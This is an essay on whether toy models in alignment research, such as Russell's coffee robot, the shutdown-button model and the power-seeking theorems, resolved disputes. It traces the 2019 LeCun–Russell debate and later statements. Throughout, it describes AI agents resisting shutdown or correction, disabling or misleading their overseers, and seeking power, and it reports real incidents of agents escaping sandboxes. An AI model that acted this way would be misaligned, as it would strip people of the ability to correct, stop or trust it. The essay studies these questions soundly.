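# Whether toy formal models have resolved or entrenched disagreements in alignment research

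## What a toy model is and how it could settle a dispute

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. Designers cannot train a system directly on what people want, so they train it on a measurable proxy and hope that a system that scores well on the proxy also does the job. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats the gap between the proxy and the true objective as the alignment problem itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites a case in which engineers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The system learned to flip the red brick over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking.

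Hardly anyone argues about the brick, but researchers disagree about what such failures imply for far more capable systems, which might resist a shutdown or gather resources that nobody meant them to have. Experiments answer part of this. But Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, point out that nobody should test by experiment whether AI could cause human extinction, and that even indirect evidence typically requires building powerful AI. So researchers have often used very small models that both sides can inspect. The best-known attempts are a story about a coffee-fetching robot, theorems about power-seeking, the off-switch game, and the grid-shaped test environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). They also include the theory of mesa-optimization (trained models that run a search of their own), counting arguments about scheming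 (good behaviour in training for the sake of other goals later), and models of what happens when a system optimizes an imperfect proxy.

### Small on purpose

Scientists in many fields build toy models, and "toy" is not an insult. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) describes them as extremely simple and highly idealized. Such a model represents something in the world, but it includes only a few causes and omits or deliberately distorts much of the rest. The paper's standard example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation. Agents of two colours start at random places on a grid, and an agent moves to an empty spot whenever fewer than about 30% of its neighbours share its colour. After a few rounds the agents are sorted into blocks by colour, although they have no preference for living in a segregated city.

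Schelling's grid shows how segregation could arise without strongly racist attitudes, but not that Chicago became segregated this way. Reutlinger and colleagues call this "how-possibly" understanding. They contrast it with "how-actually" understanding, which a toy model can give when it is based on a well-confirmed theory, as a model of the Sun and one planet is based on Newton's mechanics. Alignment's toy models look much more like Schelling's grid. Their mathematics comes from decision theory, but no well-confirmed theory guarantees that a trained neural network behaves like the agent in the equations. Anyone who applies such a model to a real network has to add a bridging assumption, which is a claim that the real system resembles the model in the respect that matters.

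A toy formal model requires its author to write down every assumption, so anyone can check what follows. Defining terms such as "goal" or "power" formally also keeps their meaning fixed, whereas in prose it can shift from one paragraph to the next. Leike and colleagues chose small environments for their experiments partly because simplicity limits confounding factors, which make results hard to interpret. A simple model can also reveal the minimal conditions for a behaviour, a use that *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) recommends in consciousness research, another field with many unresolved disputes.

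Kovarik and colleagues use a fable to show how a toy model could end an argument. Alice has built a rocket that points at the Moon and is sure it will land there. Bob replies that the rocket is too slow to arrive before the Moon moves. They agree to consult a formal model. It doesn't have to be accurate, which might demand mathematics that neither of them knows, but it must include everything Bob's argument depends on. A model with a stationary Moon therefore can't settle the dispute, however carefully they solve it. A model with a moving Moon of no stated width also fails, though less obviously, because nobody can work out from it how far the Moon must travel before the rocket misses.

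### A model with four states

Much of the formal work in alignment uses the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to what happens. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent reached that state.

A hospital delivery cart with a weak battery can be modeled with four states: Start, Charged, Delivered and Stranded. At Start, the cart can go or charge. If it goes, it delivers its parcel with probability 0.6 and is stranded with probability 0.4. If it charges, it moves to Charged, where it can only go, with a 0.9 probability of delivery. Each step subtracts 1 point and a delivery adds 10. The run ends at Delivered or Stranded.

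A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. This cart has only two, and each has an expected reward, the average over many runs:

- Go at once: −1 + (0.6 × 10) = 5
- Charge first: −1 − 1 + (0.9 × 10) = 7

Charging first earns more, so it is the optimal policy. "Optimal" here means only that no other policy in the model has a higher expected reward. The arithmetic does not show whether a cart trained by trial and error would ever find that policy.

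Many models also discount the future by multiplying each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.5, charging first is worth −1 + 0.5 × (−1 + 9) = 3, while going at once is still worth 5, so going at once becomes the optimal policy. The two policies tie at γ = 0.75, so the first result holds only if γ is higher. A critic who doubts that result can therefore question whether the cart gives the next step that much weight.

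### Instrumental convergence

The cart gets no reward for charging. If the parcel is replaced by any other errand worth *r* points, such as carrying medicine, laundry or post, and the chances of success stay the same, charging first is better whenever 0.9*r* − 2 is greater than 0.6*r* − 1, or *r* is above about 3.3.

That is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives" to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from being modified, unless designers explicitly counteracted them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gave the thesis its usual wording, which is that some things raise the chance of success for a wide range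 of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's first example is survival. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People don't have a drive to file tax returns, for example, though filing them serves many goals.

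Thorstad finds that Bostrom's sentence combines separate claims, including that certain means would help with many goals and that agents would actually pursue those means. Arguments for catastrophe need the stronger claim that agents would pursue them to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his aims, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank, because he has other values too. The cart model illustrates the gap between these claims. It includes nobody else who needs the charger, so it cannot show what a cart would do at another's expense.

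### Corrigibility

If the thesis holds for survival and for goals, a capable system has a standing reason to resist correction. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) named the property that designers would want instead. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it preserves the programmers' control over any further systems it builds. Nayebi (2026) describes the aim more simply as a system that stays open to correction, shutdown or modification if it goes wrong.

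The 2015 paper studied the idea through a toy model with a shutdown button. The agent acts, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. It earns its ordinary task score if they have not pressed, and a fixed score *c* for shutting down if they have. Choosing *c* is difficult, as some invented numbers show. If the task is worth 10 points and the programmers press half the time, an honest agent expects 5 + 0.5*c*. If the agent can give up 1 point of task score to mislead the programmers, so that they press only 10% of the time, it expects (0.9 × 9) + 0.1*c*, which is higher whenever *c* is below 7.75. If it can instead give up the point to alarm them, so that they press 90% of the time, doing so raises its expected score whenever *c* is above 10.25. At *c* = 10, the maximum task score, neither trick raises its expected score.

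Soares and colleagues chose *c* by the same rule in their simplest case. They also wanted the agent to build only successors that obey the button, and otherwise to do its task. They knew of no solution that met every requirement. They wanted "a small, formalized model" in which to begin understanding the wider problem, and did not plan to put literal buttons on real agents.

### What a quarrel over a model can be about

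People who disagree over a model like the cart or the button may be disagreeing about its derivation, its definitions or its bridging assumptions.

A dispute over the derivation is about whether the result follows from the model's assumptions. If one person denies that charging first is worth 7, another can redo the sum. Errors are harder to find in a long proof than in a short sum, but both sides accept the same method for finding them.

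Disputes over definitions last longer. A modeller may define "seeking resources" as "visiting the charger before the errand", and a critic may answer that nobody was worried about that. Kovarik and colleagues give the extreme example of an environment where the agent has two actions, labelled "help" and "harm". No result in that environment could be evidence about whether people can specify their values well enough for a machine, because the values are already specified in the labels.

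A toy model's result may not carry over to real systems. The cart's designer gave it exact probabilities and assumed that it follows the optimal policy, and a trained system may satisfy neither condition. Good modellers state such assumptions. Soares and colleagues, for example, assume that programmers can already specify what safe shutdown is, and call this unrealistic in a footnote. Leike and colleagues assume that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in their simple grids is also unlikely to behave safely in the real world. They do not assume that one that behaves safely in the grids would also be safe in the real world.

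R. I. G. Hughes drew similar distinctions in 1997, dividing the use of a model into three steps, as summarized in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation*. In denotation, parts of the model stand for parts of the world. In demonstration, the user derives a result inside the model. In interpretation, the user applies the result to the world. A proof establishes only the demonstration, so a critic can accept a theorem in full without changing their position. Thorstad, for example, does not dispute the proofs of the best-known power-seeking theorems, but he objects that "power" in them means the ability to achieve a range of goals, which an agent might want in order to save the whales, and that the theorems leave out how training shapes what an agent values.

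A model simple enough to solve may also be too simple to settle the dispute. Experts can prove which strategy is best in a simple MDP. But Kovarik and colleagues think that evaluating a full argument for AI extinction risk would require a model with, among other things, human concerns that are not built in as ready-made labels and an environment that the agent can take apart for resources. Each addition makes the model harder to solve, and they suspect that a model containing everything necessary may be beyond rigorous analysis. They allow that researchers might split the question into parts and study each with a manageable model. If they are right, a toy model is much more likely to settle one step of an argument than the whole argument.

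### How to tell whether a dispute has changed

Suppose Alice and Bob have run their model. Their dispute has *narrowed* if they agree on more than before, for instance if Alice grants that the Moon will have moved and they argue only about the rocket's speed. It has *moved* if they now disagree about a different question, for instance if Alice accepts the calculation and they argue instead about whether Bob measured her engine properly. It is *unchanged* if their positions are the same as before. It has become *entrenched* if each cites the model in support of their original view and holds that view more firmly.

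To tell these outcomes apart, an observer needs statements from both sides from before and after the model appeared. An explicit concession is the best sign that the dispute has narrowed. A test is nearly as good if both sides accept it and agree in advance on what each result would mean, because this commits them to a shared standard even before anyone runs it. A change in vocabulary is weaker evidence and often suggests that the dispute has moved to a different question. For example, people who used to argue about whether AI systems "seek power" may begin to argue about whether optimal policies do, or whether trained ones do.

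A critic who stops replying may have changed her mind, but she may also have lost patience or taken a different job, so her silence doesn't show that she agrees. A continuing dispute isn't necessarily entrenched, either. If a researcher repeats last year's opinion and adds a reference to the model, the dispute is unchanged. Calling it entrenched requires evidence that positions hardened, such as higher stated confidence or the withdrawal of an earlier concession, and some sign that the model contributed. Crediting a model with resolving a dispute requires similar care. AI systems changed enormously between 2015 and 2026, and a researcher who changed her mind in those years may have been responding to the systems rather than to the model. The clearest cases are those in which she names the model as her reason.

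## The coffee-fetching robot: Russell, LeCun and Zador in 2019

On 26 September 2019 *Scientific American* published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short opinion piece by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. They argued that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They wrote that intelligence and dominance went together among our primate ancestors, but that the survival instinct came from natural selection, which AI systems never went through. In AI, therefore, "intelligence and survival are decoupled". They noted that orangutans are highly intelligent, yet the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador worried more about AI weapons and lost jobs.

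LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where it started an argument in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* is a transcript of that argument. A commenter named Elliot Olds objected first, arguing that instrumental convergence does not depend on instinct. An AI told to make money on the stock market, he said, would resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it making money. Olds added that he had never seen LeCun answer this point. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, then made the same argument with a toy model.

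### The model written out

Russell described an MDP in which an agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. It also contains a "human" who has some probability, "however small", of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. He wrote that the optimal policy is to press the button and then fetch the coffee. He had given the agent no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct. He thought nobody could address the point because "it's a simple mathematical observation".

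Russell gave no numbers, and nobody in the thread wrote an equation. But four quantities are enough to hold both his model and the main objections to it. Let the coffee be worth 1. The person switches the robot off before it delivers with probability *p*. If the robot tries to disable the person, the attempt fails with probability *q*, because people retaliate, and the robot then earns nothing. A safeguard in the objective subtracts *h* whenever the robot makes the attempt. The robot has two policies:

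- Leave the person alone: 1 − *p*
- Disable the person, then fetch the coffee: 1 − *q* − *h*

The second is larger whenever *p* is greater than *q* + *h*. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | *p* | *q* | *h* | Leave alone | Disable | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's case | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | Disable |
| With retaliation | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.95 | Leave alone |
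| With a safeguard | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.98 | Leave alone |

With *q* and *h* at zero, the condition is just that *p* is greater than zero. A one-in-a-million chance of being switched off is enough, because an optimal policy takes even the smallest gain. That is why Russell could write "however small", but he had left out a lot. Even a delay would change the answer. If pressing the button takes one extra step and the agent discounts each step by a factor of 0.98, disabling the person is worth 0.98 and leaving them alone is worth 0.99.

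Russell left the costs out because he was making a point about motives. LeCun and Zador had reasoned that machines without an evolved survival instinct would have no cause to turn on people. A robot that has no such instinct and disables a person anyway is a counterexample, which is enough to refute that inference. Like Schelling's grid, the example shows that something could happen, but it doesn't show how often real machines would be in the robot's position.

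### Retaliation

Zador asked, "Who says that's an optimal solution?" He argued that attacking people is risky unless the robot is omnipotent, because they will fight back. They might also build "protector robots", at least as well armed as the coffee robots, whose only purpose is to stop other robots killing people. In the notation above, he was claiming that *q* is large. An omnipotent robot, he added, would have endless other ways to stay on, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. He considered the scenarios in which killing all humans is the best strategy close to "a set of measure 0", meaning almost none.

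Russell replied sarcastically, asking whether 2 + 2 is not 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. He had claimed only that disabling the human is optimal in the MDP *as he defined it*. The forcefield did not reassure him either, since safety researchers are trying to avoid robots that nobody can ever switch off. In the model, the forcefield is a third policy that earns 1, the same as disabling the person. It spares the person but leaves them with no way to stop the robot.

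Zador thought a better arithmetic analogy than Russell's was finding two numbers that add up to 4. The coffee robot that kills is then like 642 and −638, which is a correct answer but not a natural or likely one. This is a fair reply, but Russell was defending a result in a single model, while Zador was asking how common such results are across all the models one might write down. Nobody in the thread tried to work that out.

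The retaliation argument also depends heavily on the numbers. If a robot has a 1% chance of being shut down (*p*) and a 5% chance of failing when it tries to disable the person (*q*), it does better to leave the person alone. But if *p* rises to 10%, disabling the person is worth 0.95, compared with 0.90 for leaving them alone. People are more likely to reach for the switch when a robot alarms them, which raises *p*, and a more capable robot is harder to fight, which lowers *q*. Zador's objection is therefore weakest against the capable machines that Russell was worried about.

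### Why would anyone leave out the brakes?

LeCun joined in after Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, asked how he would answer Russell. He already knew the argument, he said, in the form "a robot can't fetch you coffee if it's dead", and he had five replies:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, its reason to preserve itself disappears and you can turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives with no safeguard terms.
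3. Only someone incompetent would build it without a way to add new terms later, when unforeseen bad behaviour appears.
4. Even a very intelligent machine is open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person.
5. A second machine built solely to neutralize the first would win every time, given similar computing resources, because specialized machines beat general ones.

The first reply is true in the model, where the run ends when the robot gets the coffee, but by then the robot has already disabled the person. The fourth and fifth are further reasons to think *q* is large. LeCun kept returning to the second and third, which are about *h*. He wrote that building cars without brakes would lead to fatalities, but asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave them out. He argued that instrumental convergence would matter only in a "fantasy world" where people were smart enough to build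 super-intelligent machines but still foolishly gave them "moronic objectives".

Some of the hostility predated the thread. In a *Vanity Fair* interview, Russell had called LeCun's view of self-preservation "simply and mathematically false" and said that people had explained the point to him "in very simple terms". LeCun pasted the passage into the discussion as the place where Russell called him stupid. "It's not that I don't understand it," he wrote. Nobody in the thread disputed the algebra, but LeCun objected that Russell had set *h* to zero and that no competent designer would do so.

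In the model, the safeguard works if its penalty exceeds *p* − *q*, so a penalty of 0.02 is enough when *p* is 0.01 and there is no retaliation. It is harder to decide what the penalty should apply to. If it covers disabling the person but not locking the kitchen door, the robot locks the door, nobody reaches the switch, and the robot gets the full value of 1 for the coffee. Richard Mallah, an AI safety researcher who joined the thread, argued more generally that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they have made it safe enough.

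LeCun's third reply, that terms can be added to the objective later, has a separate problem, because the robot may have a reason to prevent the change. If the person is going to rewrite the robot's objective so that it no longer fetches coffee, rather than switch it off, the calculation is the same and the robot gains by preventing the update. Omohundro had listed resistance to such changes among his basic drives more than a decade earlier. LeCun expected machines to be easier to correct than people because engineers can "physically modify their firmware", but engineers can do that only while the machine lets them, and the model gives a reason to doubt that it would.

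Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, put LeCun's question more gently. She agreed that it would be easy to build a coffee-fetching machine that ignores human values, and she called value alignment an open research challenge. But she asked, "why would we build machines that are not aligned to our values?" Russell replied that "that's what we are doing, all the time". Engineers were already using what he called the standard model of AI, which assumes a fixed and known objective, to build social media systems that maximize clicks. He wanted machines that are uncertain about what people want, and he had no hope that anyone would work out the right objective in advance and install it.

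LeCun pointed out that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. He thought this showed that people notice and correct bad objectives. Russell accepted these facts but thought they supported his own argument. Facebook's platform was not super-intelligent, but it reached billions of people for hours a day, "and yet they put the wrong objective function into it". When LeCun wrote that existential threats have to be "explicitly designed as such", Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change. He described fossil-fuel companies as fixed-objective maximizers that had foreseen global warming five decades earlier and outwitted everyone else.

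LeCun then listed what he and Russell might agree on. Nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives, must do so when bad effects emerge, and should have an easy way to train the details through interaction. He thought the remaining risk was accidentally building a system that is powerful enough to threaten humanity and has a bad objective that somehow can't be modified. This was the closest the thread came to narrowing the dispute, but the transcript doesn't show Russell accepting the list.

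### How much risk is tolerable

Bengio, who had been acting as a moderator, summed up partway through. As he understood it, LeCun and Zador thought people would be stupid to build an instinct for dominance into AI. Russell answered that dangerous behaviour can arise without one, from imperfect objectives and the subgoals that follow from them. LeCun and Zador said that people would add protective rules and could build defensive machines. Russell doubted that anyone could close the gap between the rules and what people want, and thought a powerful AI might exploit that gap as corporations exploit loopholes in the law.

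Bengio wrote that the debate came down to "whether we can handle the value misalignment problem". He wasn't sure that people could, but thought it reasonable to expect that they would. He also suspected that the others differed in their tolerance for risk, and that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success while Russell was not. The figure was Bengio's guess, and nobody defended it. Zador agreed with much of the summary, including that alignment was important and unsolved. LeCun corrected one detail, saying that his defensive machines would be more like police than soldiers and would have authority only over AI systems.

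The coffee model doesn't determine how much risk of failure is tolerable. It counts only the robot's reward, so the person's life enters the calculation only as an obstacle to getting the coffee. A 0.1% chance of failure may be fine for a kitchen appliance and intolerable for a machine that could kill everyone, but *p*, *q* and *h* don't capture that difference.

LeCun also objected to the bridging assumption. He wrote that essentially no AI system of 2019 was autonomous. Engineers trained systems in advance to optimize an objective, and the systems then carried out the task "with no regards to the objective", so they could not devise new strategies for achieving it. Until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he wrote, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". Russell did not think the details mattered, because if systems built on the standard model get better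 at achieving fixed objectives, we can foresee trouble without knowing how they will achieve them.

### Who changed their mind

A month later, one forum reader tried to improve on LeCun's defence, arguing that Russell's story conflates two kinds of machine. One is a sort of Roomba with a cup holder, whose programmers have hard-coded everything about coffee. It might injure someone, as factory machinery does, but it poses no wider threat. The other is a general servant that can fetch coffee, pass on a message or look for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. To do any of these, it must infer much that the request leaves unsaid, such as how much coffee to bring and whether to freeze it first. The reader suggested that a machine general enough to be dangerous might therefore get some of its safeguards from the same understanding that lets it do the job, without anyone having to add them separately.

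Other readers answered that a machine can understand what people mean and still optimize something else, because its objective comes from its designers and not from its understanding. That seems right, but the defence does identify a gap in the model. The robot in the MDP never has to interpret a request, so the model can't show whether learning to interpret requests would also change what a machine pursues.

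Alex Turner, who was working on theorems about power-seeking at the time, later reviewed the debate and concluded that people had not significantly changed their minds. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio and thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points, but he found the debate confused overall. In his view, the participants should have specified an environment and the objectives they thought an agent might have, then argued about how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that training produces it. Turner was hardly a neutral judge, since he was proposing his own mathematics as the remedy, but the transcript supports his conclusion. The dispute shifted from whether a machine needs an instinct to resist people to whether its designers will install good enough safeguards, but everyone finished with roughly the same view of how dangerous AI is as they had at the start.

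Bengio did change his mind, but later and for another reason. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said ChatGPT had made him realize that AI was advancing much faster than he and his colleagues had expected. He told Fortune (2026) that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem, but that his work at LawZero, an organization he founded, had since made him "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. His proposal, Scientist AI, starts from a system that makes predictions but has no goals. An attendee's notes on his February 2026 talk, *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026), compare it to the laws of physics, which yield predictions regardless of whether the outcome helps or harms anyone.

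LeCun rejected this later the same month, after Bengio spoke at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. A blog post, *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), reproduces LeCun's response. He argued that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that large language models are "intrinsically unsafe", but thought this was because they have no objectives and "merely emulate the humans" who wrote their training text. He recommended "the exact opposite" of what Bengio proposed. He said designers should give AI systems goals and build them so that they can do nothing except fulfil those goals within safety guardrails.

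In terms of the coffee model, Bengio wanted to remove the reward for coffee, so that the robot has nothing to gain from either policy. LeCun wanted to keep the reward and remove the button. That is a stronger safeguard than the one he described in 2019, because a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty in the objective, whereas a constraint rules the action out altogether. But somebody still has to specify which actions to rule out, and the locked kitchen door is as much of a problem for a constraint as for a penalty. Bengio soon made a partial concession on usefulness. By April, when Wiblin (2026) interviewed him, he had extended the design and believed that the same honest predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees.

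If anything, LeCun has grown more confident since 2019, when he disagreed that the risk of accidentally building an existential threat was high. In October 2026 he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all". Forlini asked about that year's incidents of AI agents going rogue, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes. This repeats his brakes argument, although by now someone had built the badly designed system. He also said that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", which Russell could have said of his robot. LeCun did not cite the coffee model as a reason for his confidence, so there is little basis for saying that the model entrenched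 him.

Russell still objects to fixed objectives. He now regrets popularizing the word "alignment", according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on an interview he gave in October. People took the word to mean that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. He said that specifying a goal in advance worked in the laboratory, where a robot could do little more than roll to the lift and greet a visitor, but that it becomes dangerous when a system has many more options and acts in the real world.

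Russell's 2019 model deliberately excluded a survival instinct, which the coffee robot did not need. In November, he said in Delhi that systems trained on human behaviour acquire such an instinct from it, which would give them a reason to act pre-emptively against people if they faced a general threat (Hindustan Times, *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, 2026). In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published that September, Bengio wrote that an AI system can come to protect itself through instrumental convergence, and that imitation may reinforce the tendency because self-preservation is pervasive in human writing. LeCun holds a similar view of imitation, since he too thinks language models are unsafe because they copy people.

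Evidence from real systems is hard to interpret because a language model that tries to avoid replacement might be doing what Russell's robot does, or it might be continuing the kind of story in which a character fights to stay alive. Bengio reported at the Delhi summit in February that advanced systems had tried to resist shutdown in controlled experiments, according to Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Some language models have done this in tests since 2025, and researchers dispute whether unclear instructions explain it. A model told both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown may prioritize the wrong instruction. Clearer wording could fix that, but it wouldn't change the behavior of Russell's robot, which is rewarded only for getting the coffee.

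## Theorems about power-seeking

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) found a way to count the goals that would lead an agent to behave in a given way. This is close to counting how often a robot like Russell's would turn up, which nobody in the 2019 thread had done. They released the paper that December, and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, published it in 2021.

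Some researchers speculated that intelligent agents would seek resources and power whatever their objective. Others, including LeCun and Zador, thought this idea came from projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner and colleagues wanted to clarify the disagreement with a question that doesn't depend on instincts: for how many of the possible reward functions in an environment does the best policy keep the agent's options open? They used an optimal policy to represent a highly intelligent agent, and expected later work to extend the theory to policies that real systems learn.

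### A number for power

Money helps with many goals, while a person tied to a chair can pursue very few. Turner and colleagues define power accordingly, as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they give each state of an MDP a score for it, which they write as POWER. To calculate it, draw a reward function *R* at random and work out *V*(*s*), the discounted total that the best policy for *R* would earn from state *s*. Subtract *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s* already, because the agent has no control over where it starts. Then average over many reward functions:

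POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

The fraction in front converts a total into something like a reward per step. Without it, the score would usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

In a simple example, a robot stands at a fork. The left path runs through a corridor to a single room, A. The right path runs through a hall, from which the robot can enter room B, C or D. Once the robot enters a room, it stays there and collects that room's reward at every step. Each room's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

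The robot can reach only A from the corridor. If A gives a reward of *r* per step, the total reward, excluding the corridor's own, is γ*r*/(1 − γ). The fraction in front reduces this to *r*, so the corridor's POWER is the average of *r*, which is 1/2. From the hall, the robot can choose the best of three rooms. The largest of three such random numbers averages 3/4, so the hall's POWER is 3/4.

These scores depend on which reward functions are averaged. If only room A ever gives any reward, the corridor has more POWER than the hall. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to compare the two paths without first deciding which rewards are likely.

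### Eighteen ways out of twenty-four

They solved this by shuffling the rewards. Suppose the rooms have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the corridor and hall have none. There are 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four rooms. The optimal policy goes left in the six where A has the 4, and right in the 18 where B, C or D has it.

The proof relies on swapping rewards. Exchanging A's reward with B's, C's or D's turns any assignment that favours going left into one that favours going right, and the three swaps produce three different assignments. So for any four distinct rewards, three assignments favour going right for every one that favours going left.

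Turner and colleagues call all the shuffled versions of a reward function its orbit. In their sense, a comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members support it as support the reverse. This is weaker than the everyday word, since a tie would pass, though they also give conditions under which the reverse claim fails. They proved two main results:

- States with more options have at least as much POWER, for most ways of distributing the rewards.
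- Actions that keep more options open tend to lead to more POWER and tend to be optimal.

Each state has a set of visit patterns that policies could produce from it, with later visits discounted. Here, one state has "more options" than another if its set contains a copy of the other's after some pairs of states swap labels. Swapping the labels of the corridor and the hall, and those of A and B, turns everything the robot could do on the left into something it can do on the right, where it can also choose C or D.

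Optimal actions don't always lead to the states with the most POWER. Turner and colleagues constructed an environment in which one route leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. When rewards are random, the second route is the best one two times in three, because the state with more POWER is a detour for most goals. The result about optimal actions therefore has extra conditions, including that the agent can't get into either region by some other action.

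They also proved a result that bears on shutdown. Suppose an agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited run. For most reward functions, it will not settle permanently in a given state if it has others to settle in. Modellers often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, so such agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, walking into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while walking away leaves thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions favour walking away, even though most don't resemble the game's real scoring.

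None of this predicts what a particular robot will do. If its designers put the 4 in room A, the optimal policy always goes left, and the 18 assignments that favour going right don't apply to it. Treating 18 out of 24 as a 75% chance assumes that every assignment was equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some members of an orbit more likely than others. But they thought it might be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. They also wrote that they had not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power, and they only conjectured that optimal policies would gather resources to the detriment of other agents.

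Gaining POWER does not always mean taking it from others. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's power. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves the formal study of this to others.

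### Without an optimal agent

In an early online exchange, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo told Turner that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He said the optimal policy for a human would be the best possible arrangement of neurons for reproduction, and a person who had it would probably be born knowing vast amounts of information, so we can learn nothing from it about how people behave. He also argued that an optimal policy would require infinite computing power in any environment like the real world. He compared such policies to a cheat sheet, which differs from skill even though it gives the same answers in simple cases.

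Turner answered that physicists start with a spherical cow and then add the details that matter. Ngo replied that this cow had infinite mass, so the apparent prediction that it would roll downhill was really a prediction that it would swallow the hill. Turner also argued that engineers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge on the optimal policy. But those proofs cover problems small enough for the algorithm to keep a separate entry for every state, and Ngo pointed out that hardly any hold for neural networks.

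*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the theory does not need optimality and replaced it with a broader property called retargetability. A decision procedure with a setting that somebody can change, such as a reward function, is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some way of shuffling the setting switches its choice from the first set to the second whenever it would have chosen the first. If *n* different shuffles do this and always produce different settings, then in every orbit at least *n* times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first. At the fork, *n* is 3, which gives the ratio of 18 to 6.

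The result covers agents that choose the worst outcome as well as those that choose the best, and some that learn by trial and error which action is rewarded. It excludes any procedure that makes the same choice whatever its setting.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrated the idea with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords and other items from many rooms. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores so poorly that it never leaves the first room, so changing the rewards can't send it anywhere else. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores far better and can probably learn to collect whichever items are rewarded most. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, because people want systems they can direct to many tasks. On this view, the AI agents of 2022 already had an incentive to resist shutdown but weren't capable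 of doing so.

Retargetability answers Ngo's point about infinite computing power, but the theorem counts settings without explaining where a particular one comes from. A designer chooses one setting and then trains a network with it.

### Bringing in training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to close this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that training gives an agent a goal, which works like a reward function but may differ from the one its designers used. They call a goal "training-compatible" if the agent's behaviour in training was optimal for it. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers always put the coin at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" were both training-compatible. When they later moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

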